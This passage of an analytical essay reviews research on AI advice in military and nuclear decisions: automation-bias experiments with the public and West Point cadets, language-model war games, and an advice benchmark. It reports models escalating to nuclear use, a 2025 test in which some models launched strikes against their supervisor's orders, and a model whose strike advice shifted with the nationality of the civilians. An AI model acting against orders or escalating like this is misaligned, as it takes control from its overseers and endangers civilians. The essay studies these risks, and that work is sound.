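Two rules that add little work would probably have exposed the mistake sooner. The first would require an analyst who uses AI to say so at the top of the report, as Shanahan proposed for intelligence that supports nuclear options, and to link each important claim to the original intercept or document. The second would require another analyst to read those originals before anyone plans an operation. The second rule takes more labour, but only for the few reports that could lead to the use of force.

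Schuler reports that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. One of CNN's sources said that, in targeting, there was "no real guidance for how having a human in the loop will prevent" the deaths of civilians or friendly troops.

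## Experiments with AI advice and simulated crises

Outsiders can't count how often targeting staffs catch a machine's mistakes, because the records are secret and usually only bad failures become public. In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how many people accept it. They have tested how people use AI advice on a simple military task and how language models behave in simulated crises. They have not yet measured what happens when a crew gets smaller in either kind of experiment.

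### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by their wings and tails and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden.

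After most answers, a "team member" offered an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. About half the advice was wrong, so it would have contradicted their first answer about half the time, however skilled they were. If they changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of the disagreements.

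When the adviser was an AI, describing it as well tested raised the rate of switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by 3.5. Knowledge and experience of AI mattered more. People with the least switched about 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI tend to overrate it, while those who know more also know its limits.

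However, switching is not always a mistake, because someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

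| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds | 8% | 18% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for differences in practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in it, age and sex, so the cadets' greater skill does not by itself explain why they resisted bad advice. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at about 4 to 12 percent for the cadets and 15 to 21 percent for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, as a commander would want, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

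Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, and conclude that people resist good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This finding is less secure. AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received it about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 times.

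Kahn and colleagues counted 516 rounds, which suggests that they included rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right. The cadet had nothing to correct in those rounds, so keeping the answer was not a sign of distrust.

The experiment is still encouraging about training, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of who goes to West Point. The cadets were also volunteers doing a 12-minute survey, not tired officers at the end of a night shift, and everybody worked alone. Everybody also answered before seeing the advice, so the results cannot show whether answering first protects people from a machine's errors. Kahn and colleagues also could not test whether people miss a threat because the machine fails to flag it, which is a serious danger at a warning post.

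### When a person and an AI do worse together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer working alone classifies 80 percent of aircraft correctly, an AI adviser classifies 90 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72 percent of cases, only the AI is right in 18 percent, only the officer is right in 8 percent, and both are wrong in 2 percent. Their combined accuracy then depends on how the officer handles disagreements.

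| What the officer does when the AI disagrees | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 90% |
| Follows the AI half the time, at random | 85% |
| Follows 9 in 10 correct suggestions and rejects half the wrong ones | 92% |
| Follows 2 in 10 correct suggestions and 8 in 10 wrong ones | 77% |

An officer who can't tell good advice from bad does better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI would alone. In the last row, though, the pair does worse than either would alone. To do better than the AI, the officer needs some evidence about which of them is right.

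In the nine-country study, some participants dropped a correct answer because of wrong AI advice, and others used good advice to correct a mistake. Among participants who had done badly during practice, corrections made up about 50 percent of these changes for those who knew least about AI and nearly 70 percent for those who knew most. Since the advice was right only about half the time, those who knew more must have had some ability to judge when to follow it.

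Real advisers are right far more often than that, which may make their errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Hawley saw the same problem in Patriot crews. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review, which found that the most effective ways to reduce the bias made people check the output themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. An adviser that shows a crew where to find the raw sensor data may therefore protect them better than one that explains its warning.

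### Early war games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five language models in charge of invented countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but all the models escalated to some degree. Some built up arms against one another, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict.

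*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts who played in teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in particular actions, and could be more aggressive. They also imitated individual people poorly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its actions.

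Both experiments used models that are now old. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models in 2025 and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models that reasoned longer before acting were no safer.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the simulation that attracted the most attention. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

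Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The program then revealed both actions and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further. A lead of five points won the game outright. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

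Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear levels, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the affected model received the information that the change was unintended.

| Highest level reached, share of 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
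| Threat of strategic attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | None | 7% (once, by choice) | 14% (twice, by accident) |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeats this figure and quotes Payne calling the results "sobering". The figure may overstate how often a side used a nuclear weapon, because two of the options above that level are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games in which nobody used one later, the share with actual nuclear use would fall from 20 games in 21 to 17, or 81 percent, which is still very high.

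The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when they were losing. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent backed down after only a quarter of actions at the nuclear levels.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under time pressure. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17 percent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Even so, testing only without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was in the games that had them.

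### How much the rules explain

Payne's scoring awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so a model that conceded would normally lose territory. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear war. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model deliberately chose an all-out attack only once, in this scenario.

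*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the accident rule. GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear campaign in one game and a final warning in the other, and the program turned both into all-out war. The games then ended, so GPT-5.2 could not explain that it had not intended the escalation. Payne reports the accidents but also writes in one place that GPT "proved willing" to go as far as all-out war, which the games do not show.

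Models playing under the same rules behaved very differently, so the rules cannot fully explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about defending an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models fail to de-escalate because of the texts they were trained on. Classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but few authors explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. Panda and Reddie add that a game between models is evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

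In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) offer another explanation. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts ran their own game between two nuclear-armed sides, Red and Blue. When the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

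The researchers ran each version only a few times, so the result could be due to chance. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, separately varying whether the model has a set goal and whether it picks moves from a menu. If the goal turns out to cause the result, that would be only partly reassuring, because a military staff will normally give its AI adviser a goal.

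Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that war games that use language models should not inform military plans or policy without an auditable case that this is safe. In some games a model also decides the results of the players' moves, and its judgments can themselves escalate the crisis. Matlin would use such games to look for failures in AI advisers. This is sensible because a game can reveal a fault even if it doesn't predict a real war.

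### Asking models for advice

Tests published later in 2026 use different methods from Payne's, so they are not direct replications. The most relevant is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI. It treats the model as an adviser. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended actions from a fixed list. Varying the countries and wording, and running every question five times, produced about 380,000 answers.

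In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, but Payne counted whole games. A game lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model has a 1.9 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 turns is

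1 − 0.981¹⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or 26 percent. That is still well below the rates in Payne's games, so the different way of counting explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from the scoring, the stories, an opponent who hits back, or the difference between playing a leader and advising one.

The advice was also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the crisis questions, partly because the researchers used a setting that adds some randomness to the models' answers. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences could be strategically appropriate. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the question mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

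In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

An officer could detect random inconsistency by asking the same question several times, but this would not expose a bias that affects every answer. In an informal test from November 2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether they would destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but struck in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Fitoussi found this bias only by changing the nationality. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show it, so the test is weak evidence about AI models in general, but it does show how a crew could ask one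 model 32 times and receive the same biased advice each time.

Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) endorses using language models for nuclear decisions. Their benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether a model's advice is good. It also does not include a human who might reject the advice.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
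|---|---|---|
| People identify aircraft with AI advice | How often individuals accept wrong advice | How a trained crew would behave |
| Experts and models play the same crisis | Where models act differently from people | Whether a model's advice would change the experts' choices |
| Models play national leaders | How models act under particular rules | What a human leader would do with their advice |
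| Models choose from a list of options | What they recommend, and how consistently | Whether the advice is good and whether anyone would follow it |

### The missing experiment

None of these designs varies the number of people on duty. Kahn and colleagues call for laboratory experiments with teams, and such an experiment could test crew size directly. Researchers would give trained crews of two and three officers the same missile warnings, some real and some false. Each crew would work one day with an AI adviser that sometimes made mistakes and another day without it, in random order. The warnings would differ between the two days but be equally difficult.

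The test based on the NRC's method would not include a crew of two officers working without the adviser. Adding that crew shows how much harm reducing the crew does by itself. The results below are invented and assume that the adviser is wrong about one warning in ten.

| Share of warnings misjudged | No adviser | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Average with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three officers | 10% | 3% | 25% | 5.2% |
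| Two officers | 14% | 4% | 45% | 8.1% |

Removing the third officer raises the error rate by 4 percentage points without the adviser and by 2.9 points with it. The adviser therefore offsets only about a quarter of the increase, although two officers with the adviser make fewer mistakes than three without it. These averages don't show the worst case, in which an enemy can make the adviser wrong at will and the crew misjudges 45 percent of warnings instead of 25.

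Such an experiment would need many crews. Suppose that the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent in the share of wrong advice that crews accept, using the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance. They then need about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 682

pieces of wrong advice for each size of crew. If every crew receives ten, that means 69 crews of each size. A careless crew will tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, however, and even a modest correlation of 0.1 between its answers raises the number to about 130. The experiment would then need 390 officers in crews of three and 260 in crews of two, or 650 altogether.

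That is almost twice the estimated 342 officers in all the Minuteman launch crews, so the armed forces could not run the experiment with nuclear specialists alone. They could start with air-defence soldiers or cadets, then check the main results on a smaller number of warning officers. Time is another obstacle. If the adviser is wrong about one warning in ten, a crew must judge 100 warnings to receive ten pieces of bad advice, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each.

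Researchers would also have to give every crew the same sources of information. If a third officer brought a separate satellite feed, they could not tell whether the extra person or the extra evidence had helped. In a later version, they could give the feed to some crews of each size and withhold it from others. They could also have half the crews record a judgment before seeing the advice.

Researchers would need to test decision authority separately, keeping the crew and the AI adviser constant. Some crews would have to approve each warning before it went to their commander, while for others it would go automatically unless an officer stopped it. Researchers would count the false warnings that reached the commander and the warnings of real attacks that did not. The results would differ most when officers were too busy to respond, because a false warning from the adviser would be held back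 if it needed approval but would reach the commander if officers could only veto it.
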